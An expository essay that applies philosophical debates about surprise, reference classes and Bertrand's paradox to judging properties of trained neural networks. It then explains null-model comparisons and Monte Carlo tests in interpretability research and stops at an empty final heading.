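# Surprising compared with what? Choosing the alternatives against which a trained model's properties are judged

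## What makes a property of a trained model surprising?

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many simple steps. In a language model, the input numbers represent a piece of text, and the output numbers are probabilities for the next word or word fragment. The steps are arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored constants called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple fixed function. Large models have many billions of weights, and two networks with the same layout but different weights can behave completely differently.

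Developers start with random values for a network's weights, then adjust them by training. They run the network on a batch of examples, measure how wrong its outputs are with a single number, the loss, and calculate whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. They then change every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeat the process with the next batch. This is called gradient descent. The initial weights and the order of the examples are random, and a single number, the seed, determines both. The architecture, data, loss, optimiser and settings, which developers choose before the run, make up the training recipe. The same recipe with a new seed gives a different network, often with about the same loss.

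Developers know how they built and trained a network and can print out every weight, but they may still have no idea how it does what it does. To find out, interpretability researchers look for patterns of internal activity that match a recognisable concept, or for groups of weights that carry out a recognisable step. One common tool is the linear probe. The researcher fits a weighted sum of the activations in one layer to predict something, such as the latitude of a city mentioned in the text. If the probe also works on cities that were not used to fit it, the researcher reports that location can be read from that layer.

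A property here is a yes-or-no or measurable feature that many different models could share. When researchers find that a trained model has some property, they often call the finding surprising, usually to suggest that it is no accident and that something about training must explain it. Philosophers have argued over this kind of inference for decades, mostly using examples with coins and dice, where the alternatives are easy to list.

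### Improbable is not yet surprising

A fair coin tossed 20 times can produce 2²⁰ (1,048,576) different sequences, each with probability 2⁻²⁰. Most people would suspect the coin if it landed heads 20 times in a row, but not if it produced HTTHHTHHHTTHTHTTTHHT, although the two sequences are equally improbable with a fair coin. Some sequence had to come up, a point that the statistician David Hand calls the law of inevitability. The philosopher Dan Baras gives the example of a sandbox in *Introducing an idea*, the first chapter of his 2022 book. Its grains lie in one of an enormous number of possible arrangements, and nobody thinks that the arrangement needs explaining.

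If a network's weights are picked at random, any exact setting is extremely improbable, and so is getting a working language model. But the exact weights of a dull network are also extremely improbable, so this alone doesn't make a network surprising.

In information theory, the surprisal of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p. A fair coin toss that lands heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, and because the surprisals of independent events add up, any exact sequence of 20 tosses has a surprisal of 20 bits. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, uses the same unit to score explanations of what a network does. But surprisal depends only on p, so a suspicious sequence has the same surprisal as a jumbled one of the same length.

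Surprisal also depends on how the outcome is described. The jumbled sequence above contains exactly ten heads, as do 184,756 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences. Described only as "ten heads", it has a probability of 17.6% and a surprisal of 2.5 bits. Twenty heads stays at 20 bits, since only one sequence fits that description. This helps a little, because we are now judging a kind of outcome instead of a single outcome. But it doesn't settle who chooses the kind, or why a low probability should make anyone doubt the coin.

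### Horwich's rival hypothesis

Paul Horwich answered the second of those questions in *Probability and Evidence* (1982). His account is the main target of Baras's *Why Do Certain States Of Affairs Call Out For Explanation?* (2018). On Horwich's account, an outcome E is surprising when it is very improbable given what we believed, and when some rival view of the circumstances, K, would make it highly probable. K must be implausible at first, but not hopelessly so. Observing E then makes C, the circumstances we took for granted (the coin is fair, the tosses are independent), much less probable.

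Bayes' theorem gives the size of the shift:

P(K|E) / P(C|E) = P(K) / P(C) × P(E|K) / P(E|C)

Suppose one coin in 1,000 has two heads and the rest are fair. The odds that a coin picked at random has two heads are 1 to 999. A two-headed coin is certain to land heads 20 times in a row, while a fair coin does so with probability 2⁻²⁰, so seeing 20 heads multiplies the odds by 1,048,576, to about 1,050 to 1. Ten heads would make the odds roughly even. If only one coin in a billion had two heads, the odds after 20 heads would still be about 950 to 1 in favour of a fair coin, so the rival must not start out too improbable.

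A two-headed coin cannot produce the jumbled sequence, but one can invent a rival explanation that would, such as a conjuror who controls the coin and wanted exactly that sequence. Baras makes this point with dice. A die that lands 3535353535 seems to need explaining, and the only rival explanation that comes to mind is a magician who likes that pattern. But a magician who likes 1642346124 would explain that sequence equally well, though nobody finds it remarkable.

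The priors partly answer the question. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a conjuror is at work, and that he is equally likely to want any of the 1,048,576 possible coin sequences. The observed sequence is 1,048,576 times as likely if he wanted it as it is by chance, but the hypothesis that he wanted it started with only 1/1,048,576 of the conjuror's probability. The odds on a conjuror therefore stay at 1 to 999. A patterned sequence raises those odds only because conjurors, and machines too, are more likely to produce it than any given jumble.

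Baras accepts that considering only rivals with a non-negligible prior gives the right verdicts, but he objects that judging the evidence surprising then adds nothing to the inference. If P(E|K) = 0.9, P(K) = 0.01 and P(E) = 0.01, Bayes' theorem raises the probability of the rival K from 1% to 90%, and no one has to judge first that E calls for explanation. This is a problem for philosophers who hoped that "calls for explanation" was an independent reason for belief. It seems helpful, though, to someone who wants to know whether a coin is fair or whether a network has a property by accident, because they can skip that judgment.

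He makes two further points that apply to networks. The first is that Horwich's account treats two conditions as one, though an outcome can lower our belief in C without any alternative making that outcome probable. If P(E) = 0.001, for example, the outcome E can take our belief in C from 90% down to 50% even though the only alternative gives E a probability of just 0.5%. A researcher in that position has good reason to doubt the default picture but no alternative that predicts what she saw. The second point is that the probability that has to be low is the outcome's probability given a particular belief, not its overall probability. In the coin example, the overall probability of 20 heads is about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the two-headed coin, while the probability of 20 heads *given a fair coin* is tiny. A claim that a network's property is surprising therefore has to name the belief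 on which the property was improbable.

George Schlesinger and later David Harker thought that surprise remains even after we have ruled out every rival hypothesis, and they counted this against Horwich. If we knew for certain that a die was fair and it then landed on five ten times in a row, we would be more astonished than ever. Baras replies that astonishment is a fact about us. If the die is known to be fair, the right conclusion is that the fives were a coincidence, as Horwich's account implies. *Why throwing 92 heads in a row is not surprising* (2017) goes further and sides with Guildenstern, the character in Tom Stoppard's play who watches a coin land heads 92 times and decides that none of the tosses should surprise him, since each was as likely to be heads as tails. If he is certain that the coin is fair, he can learn nothing about it from the tosses. But if he has even a slight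 doubt, each head doubles the odds that it is two-headed rather than fair, and 92 doublings will overwhelm almost any prior.

### Improbable kinds, and doubts about the whole idea

Baras's article *Calling for Explanation* (2020) reconstructs Schlesinger's own account, in which a fact calls for explanation when it belongs to a relevant type and it was very improbable that any fact of that type would occur. This test doesn't involve a rival hypothesis. Twenty rolls of a die that go 12345612345612345612 call for explanation because they are orderly, and very few sequences are. The rolls 21454523332651115654 don't, because they are messy, like nearly all other sequences.

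Kolmogorov complexity, one candidate measure of order that Baras mentions, is the length of the shortest program that prints a sequence. Only 2,047 binary programs have ten bits or fewer, so at most about one in 512 of the 20-toss sequences can have a program that short. Which sequences have one depends on the programming language. But something can call for explanation without being orderly. Baras imagines a thrown stone that darts about at random instead of following an arc, which calls for explanation if anything does.

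The weak spot is the word "relevant", because every outcome belongs to some improbable type, if only the type "sequences identical to this one". What we know also affects which types we notice. If twelve rolls of a ten-sided die give 314159265359, the result looks unremarkable until someone recognises π to twelve figures. "A linear probe reads location from layer 6" is also a type, and nothing in the network marks it as the relevant one, so the researcher has to make that choice.

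In the 2022 book Baras gives up the search for a property that all such facts share, and argues that ordinary Bayesian reasoning and induction from past cases are enough without one. He says that we distrust an alternating run of coin tosses, HTHTHT…, because experience has taught us that natural constraints often produce simple patterns. In a review of the book, also titled *Calling for Explanation*, Harjit Bhogal (2024) answers that every simple pattern of tosses he has ever seen was due to chance. He also suspects that the appeal to past cases is circular. The faint radiation left over from the Big Bang has almost exactly the same temperature, 2.725 K, in regions of the sky too far apart ever to have interacted, and cosmologists came to favour inflationary theories in large part because they explain this uniformity. A random-looking pattern would not have troubled them. If scientists chose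 their theories partly by asking which ones explain the striking facts, then the record of accepted theories is not independent evidence that striking facts have explanations.

Baras also admits that he has no full account of why we would be so sure that there was an explanation if physicists magnified subatomic particles and found a beautiful poem on each one. We have too little past experience to base priors on in that case.

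Bhogal's worry seems right for cosmology, where we can observe only one universe. It has less force for neural networks, because a laboratory that can afford it can retrain the network with new seeds and count how often the property appears. With those counts and a rival hypothesis, the Bayesian calculation is enough, and researchers don't have to settle what "calls for explanation" means. Without a rival hypothesis, the worry stands, and a finding can look like the poem on the particles.

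### What a claim of surprise needs

The coin calculation used four things, and a claim that a network is surprising needs the same four. The first is a property, such as "all heads", rather than the exact outcome, which is always improbable. The second is a set of alternatives, or reference class, such as the million or so possible sequences of coin flips or the other models a network might have been. The third is a probability distribution over those alternatives. The fourth is a rival explanation that makes the property likely.

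It is hard to assign a probability to a property of a trained network. Every sequence of fair coin flips of a given length is equally likely, but nothing comparable holds for networks. Also, once someone has fixed the recipe and the seed, training has only one possible result, apart from small hardware effects. Even a result with probability 1 can surprise people, if they had no reason to expect it. *What Makes Something Surprising?* (Baras and Na'aman) gives a mathematical example in which the Fibonacci numbers, each written one decimal place further along, add up to exactly 1/89 (0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0002 + 0.00003 + 0.000005 + …). To give a network's property a probability below 1, a researcher has to let something vary, such as the seed, or say whose uncertainty the probability describes.

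Suppose a researcher thinks it 10% likely that training on text leads a network to represent places, and expects a location probe to succeed 90% of the time if it does. If the probe succeeds on only 1% of networks that do not represent places, a success multiplies the odds by 90, raising them from 1:9 to 10:1. If it succeeds on 60% of those networks, perhaps because it is flexible enough to extract the answer from almost anything, the same success raises the odds only to 1:6. The researcher may well be equally astonished in both cases.

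Baras and Na'aman's own theory helps explain why astonishment is a poor guide. They hold that a fact is surprising to someone if it is both unexpected and significant to that person. The significance can be personal, moral, epistemic or aesthetic. A couple from Tennessee beat odds of 292 million to one to win a lottery. This merits surprise from their friends but not from strangers, though the odds are the same for both. If the couple had won $533 million on their 53rd anniversary with the 533rd ticket they had ever bought, everyone might fittingly be surprised because the coincidence is pretty, but that would not make the lottery more likely to have been rigged. A plot of a network's internal activity can be pretty in the same way, but only epistemic significance gives a reason to look for a mechanism.

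### Properties chosen after looking

All of this assumes that the researcher chose the property before examining the model, but often she did not. If she checks 100 independent properties, each of which would turn up by chance in 1% of models, she has about a 63% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With 500 properties, the chance is over 99%. It is lower if the properties tend to occur together, but she is unlikely to know by how much. She may be tempted to treat a property found this way as surprising, which is an example of what Hand calls the law of selection. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Improbability Principle* describes this law as making miracles out of routine events by choosing the criteria afterwards.

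Baras gives an example from the day he was due to present this project at a colloquium. The projector failed, the administrator was off sick, the secretaries were all out, he had to change rooms and start late, and then security staff evacuated the building over a suspicious object. He found it hard not to conclude that the universe was against him, though he thinks that conclusion was irrational. Nobody had listed those mishaps in advance, and a different set would have made just as good a story.

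A property is weaker evidence against accident if the researcher picks it out only after looking at the model. If she named it beforehand and it had a 1% chance of arising by accident, finding it can multiply the odds on a rival explanation by up to 100. Finding at least one of a hundred such properties can multiply those odds by at most 1.6, since accident alone would produce a match 63% of the time. She could set a stricter threshold for each property, say 1 in 10,000, which brings the chance of any accidental match back to about 1%. But she would need to know how many properties she would have been willing to notice, and a person browsing through a model's internals keeps no list of them. A simpler remedy is to write down the property she noticed and look for it in a network trained from a new seed. If it was a fluke of the first run, it has a 1% chance of appearing again. Finding it again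 would still not show that training produced it, because the two networks share an architecture, which might produce the property on its own.

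## Why does the verdict depend on the set of alternatives?

A researcher who retrains her network from a new seed is comparing it with other networks from the same recipe, but she could have chosen a different set of alternatives. Suppose a location probe succeeds on 5% of random weight settings for her architecture, 60% of networks with that architecture trained on text of any kind, and 98% of networks produced by her exact recipe. Her network belongs to all three sets, and all three percentages are correct, but the surprisal of the probe's success is 4.3 bits, 0.7 bits or 0.03 bits depending on which set she uses.

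### One case, many classes

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The logician John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis). John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, must decide whether to go. Both statistics can be true, but they don't determine how Madeira affects people who are both English and consumptive. If such people are a small part of both groups, Madeira might help all of them or none.

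Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are long-run frequencies, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. If doctors have records of consumptive English people in Madeira, John Smith should go by those. If they have none, Reichenbach had no formula to offer and thought the only course was to collect them. But every added detail shrinks the class and leaves fewer records. Eventually the class contains only John Smith, and the frequency is 0 or 1. The same happens with a network if the class is "this recipe with this seed".

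Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that frequentists are not the only ones with this problem. His targets include people who read probabilities as credences, or degrees of belief. Some of them accept any set of credences that obeys the rules of probability. John Smith may then be 90% or 10% confident in Madeira, as he likes, and the problem never arises, but the theory doesn't help him decide. Others require credences to fit the evidence. The obvious evidence here is the frequencies, so he must again choose between them. Hájek concludes that the problem affects every theory informative enough to guide our reasoning.

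Hájek does think that half of the problem can be dissolved. Asking for *the* probability that Madeira would help John Smith is incomplete, because a probability is always the probability of one thing given another. The probability is 90% given that he is consumptive and 10% given that he is English, and these figures don't contradict each other. Hájek concedes that the practical half of the problem remains, because John Smith still has to decide which figure to act on.

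Bayesians say, reasonably up to a point, that a man judging how he would fare in Madeira should condition on everything he knows. That settles how to describe him, but a frequency is rarely available for people who fit the full description, so he has to judge which details matter. He has to consider his lungs but can ignore his eye colour if it makes no difference to how people fare there. The choice of class then becomes a claim about causes, which might be wrong and which data can correct.

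*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues instead that the problem shrinks for someone who makes many predictions at once. If two ways of classifying patients give different forecasts for a large group, the outcomes in that group will show that at least one set of forecasts is inaccurate. The paper grants that statistics alone cannot settle an individual case. Its argument is therefore of little help to someone who has a single trained network, though it should help a laboratory that trains thousands of small ones.

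### Bertrand's chord

When there are no frequencies to go by, people often fall back on the principle of indifference, which is that we should give possibilities equal probability if we know of no reason to favour one over another. Jacob Bernoulli had an early version, and John Maynard Keynes gave it its present name. For a die we know nothing about, the principle gives each face a probability of 1/6. People have reasoned in the same way about the goals an AI system might acquire in training.

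Most sets of alternatives don't come with a list, as the six faces of a die do. In the 1880s the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a puzzle that shows what can go wrong. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle of radius R, then pick one of the circle's chords at random. How likely is this chord to be longer than the triangle's sides?

Each side of the triangle lies R/2 from the centre, and chords get longer as they get closer to the centre. So the chord is longer than a side exactly when its midpoint is less than R/2 from the centre. There are three natural ways to continue:

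- Pick one end of the chord, which by symmetry could be any point on the circumference, and turn the triangle so that one corner is there. The chord can leave that point at any angle from 0° to 180° to the tangent. It is longer than a side if it falls inside the triangle's 60° corner. If all angles are equally likely, the answer is 60/180, or 1/3.
- Pick a direction for the chord, then its distance from the centre. The distance can be anything from 0 to R, and the chord is longer if it is below R/2. If all distances are equally likely, the answer is 1/2.
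- Pick the midpoint. It can lie anywhere in the circle, and the chord is longer if it lies in the inner circle of radius R/2, which has a quarter of the area. If all points are equally likely, the answer is 1/4.

Both calculations represent ignorance by spreading probability evenly, but one spreads it over distance and the other over area. The first puts half the probability in the inner circle, and the second puts a quarter there.

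Nicholas Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, gives the technical reason. There are infinitely many chords, and any single one has probability zero, so we can't be indifferent between individual chords. We can only be indifferent between *sets* of chords of equal size, which requires a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to sets. Indifference doesn't supply that measure, and Shackel argues that chords have no natural one. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) goes further. On its reading, indifference requires only that the answer stay the same when the circle is rotated, and for every number p between 0 and 1, some distribution meets that condition and gives the answer p.

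### Jaynes's answer from symmetry

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought the principle had been unfairly blamed. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973) he pictured the chord as a long straw tossed onto a circle on the floor. Bertrand's question doesn't specify which way the observer faces, how big the circle is or exactly where it lies. Jaynes argued that if the question has a definite answer, that answer can't depend on any of these.

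He looked for f(r), the probability per unit of area that the chord's midpoint lies at distance r from the centre. Rotation tells us that f depends on r alone. For size, he drew a small circle inside the large one, with the same centre, and required the straws that cross both to follow the same law in each. This leaves only one family of solutions:

f(r) = q r^(q−2) / (2πR^q)

where q is any positive number. Adding this up over the inner circle gives a probability of (1/2)^q for a longer chord. Bertrand's second answer is the case q = 1 and his third is q = 2. The first method drops out, because straws whose ends were spread in its way around one circle would not be spread that way around a smaller one. Finally, Jaynes shifted the circle sideways. One straw can cross both the old and the new circle, and the two sets of chords follow the same law only if q = 1. So the answer is 1/2.

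Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws from a standing position at a circle five inches across. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses matched the predicted distribution very closely.

*Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) shows, however, that Bertrand's other answers can be defended in the same way. Suppose we throw a dart with a straw pivoting on it, and turn the straw until the dart marks the midpoint of the chord. If we then shift the circle, the midpoint stays where it is and the chord changes, whereas with Jaynes's straws the line stayed fixed and the midpoint moved. "The position of the circle should not matter" now means that the dart is equally likely to land at every point of the floor, so q = 2 and the answer is 1/4. A third procedure, which chooses both the endpoint and the direction with a spinner, gives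 1/3.

Drory also did an experiment in which he stood a thin stick upright at a random point on the edge of a circle and let it fall. In 363 of 700 releases, the stick fell across the circle, and 123 of those falls made a chord longer than the triangle's side. That is 33.9%, close to 1/3. Under Jaynes's answer, the expected number was about 181, far more than 123. Neither experiment refutes the other, because the two men picked chords in different ways.

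Shackel makes a related objection, that Jaynes solved a narrower problem than Bertrand's. Jaynes's argument ties each chord in one circle to the chords that the same line cuts in other circles. This is reasonable for straws, but Bertrand never mentioned lines that extend beyond the circle. Being indifferent between the methods themselves doesn't help either. Averaging the three answers gives 13/36, but there are infinitely many other methods, and to average over all of them we need a measure on the set of methods, which raises the same paradox again.

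Jaynes himself did not see how to apply his method to an older puzzle. A mixture is at least half wine, and we want the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. If we spread probability evenly over the fraction of wine, which runs from 1/2 to 1, the answer is 1/2. If we spread it evenly over the ratio of water to wine, which runs from 0 to 1, the answer is 1/3, because the mixture is at least three-quarters wine when the ratio is at most 1/3.

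His explanation of why his prediction came true survives, and it is a substantial part of his argument. He grants that not knowing which of two events is likelier doesn't make them equally frequent. His prediction rested on a fact about the thrower. Someone too clumsy to be sure of hitting the circle is also too clumsy to produce one pattern of chords here and a different one an inch to the left. Once we know the procedure, symmetry is a good way to work out its consequences. D'Agostini (2015), in *Bertrand 'paradox' reloaded*, reaches much the same conclusion and recommends asking practical questions instead of appealing to abstract principles. Shackel would object that this abandons the principle of indifference, which was supposed to work when we *don't* know the procedure. He is right, but a researcher who studies networks doesn't need the general principle if she can find out the procedure.

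### The constants of nature

People have argued for decades about a case in physics where nobody knows the procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* entry explains that, according to many physicists, the universe can support life only because its laws, constants and early conditions are very nearly what they are. (This is unrelated to the fine-tuning of AI models.) Some people attribute this to luck, while others expect a deeper theory to show that it is not a coincidence. Still others infer that a designer chose the values, or that many universes exist with different values.

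Arguments for a designer or for many universes often start with a seemingly harmless inference. Suppose that life needs some constant to lie between 1.000 and 1.001. The inference is that the constant was very unlikely to land there by chance, because that range is a tiny part of the values it might have had.

McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001), in *Probabilities and the Fine-Tuning Argument*, deny that this follows. If the constant could have been any positive number, and we treat equal intervals equally, then the intervals from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and so on must all have the same probability. There are infinitely many of these intervals, so their total probability is infinite if each has a probability above zero, and zero if each has probability zero. Probabilities must add up to one, so no such distribution exists (in mathematical terms, the measure cannot be normalised).

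Calling any finite interval an infinitely small part of an infinite line doesn't solve this problem, because the width of the interval then no longer matters. If life were possible anywhere between 0.001 and 10,000,000, we would have to be just as amazed as by a much narrower range. *The Beginning and the End (2013)* gives a more extreme example, a range that extends 10^(10^10) units to either side of the actual value. That range still gets probability zero, though few people would call such a universe finely tuned.

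Pruss (2005), in *Fine- and coarse-tuning, normalizability, and probabilistic reasoning*, accepts the comparison and also defends the argument from the wide range. He questions countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of separate possibilities must add up to the probability of the whole, even when the possibilities form an infinite list. Without that rule, every finite interval can have probability zero while the whole line has probability one. This keeps the even spread but has a serious drawback, because we would have to be certain in advance that the constant was bigger than any number anyone could name.

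Most defenders prefer a finite range. The philosopher Robin Collins proposes to count only the values for which physicists can work out whether life would be possible. An even distribution over a finite range adds up to one, so this answers the objection about normalisation. Oddly, though, the improbability of life would change if physicists learned to do the calculation for a wider range, even if nothing about the universe had changed. Collins can reply that he is describing credences, which ought to change as we learn more, but it isn't obvious that learning to do more calculations should count as evidence about the constant.

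In *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing* (2017), the astrophysicist Luke Barnes lets the laws of physics limit the range of values the constants could take. He also argues that the McGrews and Vestrup's argument proves too much. A theory with adjustable constants makes predictions only once we have a distribution over those constants, so if no such distribution could be justified, physicists couldn't use Bayesian methods to test any such theory. *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning* (Colyvan, Garfield and Priest, 2005) had objected that a finite range begs the question unless someone gives an independent argument for the shape of the distribution. Barnes thinks a uniform distribution over the range the laws allow is reasonable, even cautious.

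He is right that physicists need *some* distribution, but that doesn't show they have the right one, and the choice makes a great difference. If we spread the probability evenly from 0 to 10, the earlier interval from 1.000 to 1.001 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. If we spread it evenly from 0 to a million, the interval's probability is 1 in a billion. If we instead treat each factor of ten between a millionth and a million as equally likely, it is about 1 in 28,000.

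The probability of a range can depend more on the shape of the distribution than on the width of the range. *Is Cosmological Tuning Fine or Coarse?* (2021) illustrates this with a bell curve. If the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, the interval from −0.6745 to 0.6745 has probability one half, while the infinitely long interval below minus a billion has a probability of almost zero.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder generalizes the complaint in *Screams for Explanation* (2018). Physicists who find it suspicious that two numbers nearly cancel usually assume an almost even distribution between −1 and 1, often without saying so. If they assumed a distribution only 10⁻¹⁴ wide, differences of that size would be typical. Objecting that such a narrow distribution is itself finely tuned requires a probability distribution over distributions, which leads to the regress that Shackel found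 with chords.

### Frequencies or reasoned credences

A strict frequentist can avoid this problem by refusing to assign a probability without a frequency. We can observe only one universe, so the physical constants have no frequencies, and fine-tuning arguments lack the probabilities they need. Richard von Mises argued similarly that, in Bertrand's chord problem, how the needles fall is a question of fact that the probability calculus can't settle.

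As a general rule this is too strict. A poker player who has never kept a tally can work out that she will be dealt four of a kind in one hand out of 4,165, and she can sensibly bet on that basis. Jaynes gives the example of James Clerk Maxwell, who had no frequency data on molecules but judged which of their arrangements were equally possible, and so predicted how the viscosity of a gas depends on its density. The prediction seemed to defy common sense, but experiments confirmed it. It matters, though, that both calculations could have failed. If four of a kind kept turning up every hundred hands, the player would conclude that someone was shuffling badly. We can't test a probability assigned to our universe in this way, because we can't draw another universe.

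Frequentists also have to choose alternatives, as John Smith found. They have to define a repetition by stating what stays fixed and what varies, and they need enough repetitions to estimate a rate. Bayesians don't need repetitions, but they have to give a range of possibilities, a distribution over it that sums to one, and a reason for the distribution's shape. They should also report how much the answer changes under other reasonable distributions. The claim that only a tiny part of the possibilities would have produced a result meets neither the frequentist nor the Bayesian standard.

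Developers of neural networks have most of what cosmologists lack. They specify the initialisation distribution, from which the starting weights are drawn, in a few lines of code. It is often a bell curve around zero, whose total probability is one even though a weight could in principle be any number, so nobody has to assume that all starting weights are equally likely. (Volumes in parameter space can still be infinite, which causes separate problems.) Developers can also rerun the training recipe with new seeds and count the results to estimate the outcome distribution, which is how often the recipe produces each kind of network.

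Suppose a property appears in 15 of 20 runs. A frequentist estimates its rate at 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%. A Bayesian who began by treating every rate as equally likely now gives it a 73% chance of appearing in the next run, and one who began by favouring rates near 0% and 100% might give it 74%. After twenty runs, the choice of prior makes almost no difference here, whereas with the constants of nature a change of prior moved the answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion.

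Even with more runs, the researcher still has to choose what to hold fixed. If she changes only the seed, she learns whether the property is typical of her recipe. If she also changes the training text, she may find that the property is rare, and both results can be correct. She has to decide which comparison bears on her claim, just as Drory and Jaynes each had to decide how to pick a chord. With the largest models, she may be able to do only one run. She would then have to estimate the rate from smaller models and decide, as in John Smith's problem, whether they belong in the same class as the large one.

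## Which comparison models do interpretability studies use?

Retraining a large network usually takes about as much compute as the original training, so interpretability researchers tend to use comparisons that need less. They build a null model, which resembles the trained network but lacks the mechanism they are looking for, and run the same analysis on both. If the null model scores as well as the trained network, the score is not evidence for the mechanism.

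Neuroscience has a well-known example of what can happen without this check. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Even when BERT's weights are random, some of its activations correlate significantly, by the usual threshold, with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews. Correcting for the number of tests would remove that result. The harder cases are results that are far above chance but no higher than a random network's.

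In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision, can still look plausible when the network's weights are randomised. Around the same time, other researchers found that probes could recover linguistic information quite accurately from random embeddings.

### What each comparison tests

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or word fragments) and look up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The embeddings then pass through a stack of blocks that combine information from different tokens. Training sets both the embeddings and the weights in the blocks, so a researcher can randomise either or both.

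The table lists the common comparisons, with the location probe as the example.

| Comparison | What the researcher does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Predicts the average location for every city | Do the activations say anything about location? |
| Random weights | Redraws every weight but keeps the architecture | Did training matter, or are the architecture and the input enough? |
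| Random blocks, trained embeddings | Redraws the weights in the blocks only | Do the trained blocks add anything to the embeddings? |
| Shuffled weights | Rearranges the trained weights within each layer | Does the arrangement of the weights matter, or only their sizes? |
| Rotated activations | Applies a random rotation to one layer's activations | Does the property depend on individual neurons? |
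| Shuffled labels | Gives each city the coordinates of another | Would the probe have fitted any labels equally well? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Uses a copy of the network saved during training | Had the property already appeared by then? |
| Other training data | Trains the same architecture on different text | Does the property depend on this data, or would other data do? |

Guessing is the easiest of these to beat. Even a probe on a random network may beat it, because the network still receives the name of the city, and the probe can use whatever information about that name survives the random layers. Shuffled labels are nearly as easy to beat. Comparing against them can reveal a probe so flexible that it fits noise, but a probe that works on a random network will pass this test too.

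Rotating a layer's activations preserves all the distances and angles between them, so an ordinary linear probe can undo the rotation by rotating its own weights, and its score stays the same. Comparing the layer with a rotated copy therefore can't show whether it encodes location. But if a researcher claims that one particular neuron tracks latitude, the claim should fail on the rotated copy, because rotation mixes that neuron with all the others.

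Most of these comparisons take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several take no more than running the network once over the data. Only the last one in the table requires a new training run.

### The Monte Carlo test

A single random network may score unusually high or low, so a researcher needs several. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a simple test. The researcher chooses a score, such as the probe's accuracy, and computes it for the trained network and for B null models. The p-value is

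p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If the trained network were just another draw from the null distribution, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of the trained network and B null models, so it would rank first with probability 1/(B + 1). Without the added 1, which counts the trained network, a network that ranked above all of 20 null models would get a p-value of zero, a stronger claim than 20 draws can support.

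With B = 20 null models, a trained network that beats all of them gets p = 1/21, or about 0.048, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one null model matches it, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. With B = 100, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.0099, and p stays below 0.05 if up to four null models match the trained network (5/101 ≈ 0.0495). The test is valid for any B, but a larger B gives finer steps between possible p-values.

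Researchers rarely test just one layer, however. The standard BERT has 12, and a simple correction for 12 tests requires a p-value of 0.05/12, or 0.0042. Reaching that threshold takes at least 239 null models, so 100 are not enough. Alternatively, the researcher can score every network by its best layer and run a single test. The null models then have the same opportunity as the trained network to produce a layer that scores well by chance. This also partly addresses the problem of properties chosen after looking, as long as she can repeat the whole search on each null model.

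The paper states that no dead salmon can remain once the null models have fully random weights. This is slightly overstated, because at a threshold of 0.05 up to one random network in 20 will still pass. But the researcher now knows the error rate, which she wouldn't if she compared the network only with guessing.

### Three probes against random networks

The same paper applies the test to three probes, each with 100 null models.

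The first probe predicts whether a film review is positive or negative from the activations in a single layer of BERT, averaged across a sentence. It uses 1,000 sentences for training and testing. The probe's accuracy is well above chance at every layer, but at no layer is it statistically distinguishable from the accuracy obtained with the same layer in randomly reinitialised copies of BERT.

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. A random network gives "terrible" the same meaningless vector each time, so averaging the vectors in a sentence preserves some trace of which words occurred. The probe can learn from its labelled examples that the trace of "terrible" goes with bad reviews. The trained BERT's lead over the random copies also grows towards the last layers, although it is never statistically significant. Each probe fits 768 coefficients on about 900 sentences, so noise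 in the probes may be hiding part of a real difference.

The second probe predicts each word's part of speech, using 500 sentences. It works best in BERT's middle layers, as earlier studies had found. All the layers look informative compared with guessing the most common label, but only the middle layers stay significant compared with random copies, and by much smaller margins. The early and late layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the embeddings and survives random layers. The comparison with random copies therefore measures what the trained network adds.

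The third probe predicts the latitude and longitude of places from their names, in Pythia-160m, an open language model with about 160 million weights. The score is R², the share of the variation in coordinates that the probe predicts (0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect). The embeddings alone give an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above guessing. Random blocks lower this to about 0.38 by the last layer. Trained blocks give slightly higher scores than random ones, and by the final layers the trained network is about 25 standard deviations above its null models.

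That is a clear result for the blocks, but this last experiment randomises only the blocks and keeps the trained embeddings. Anything the embeddings learned about geography in training therefore contributes to the null model's score, so the comparison can't show whether the R² of 0.45 came from training. Random embeddings might also score above zero, since places in the same region often share fragments of their names. Measuring how far above zero would require a null model with random embeddings.

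The distances of 100 and 25 standard deviations also show the size of the gap, which the p-value does not. With 100 null models, a network that beats them all gets p = 0.0099, whether it does so narrowly or by a wide margin.

### Structure that is there before training

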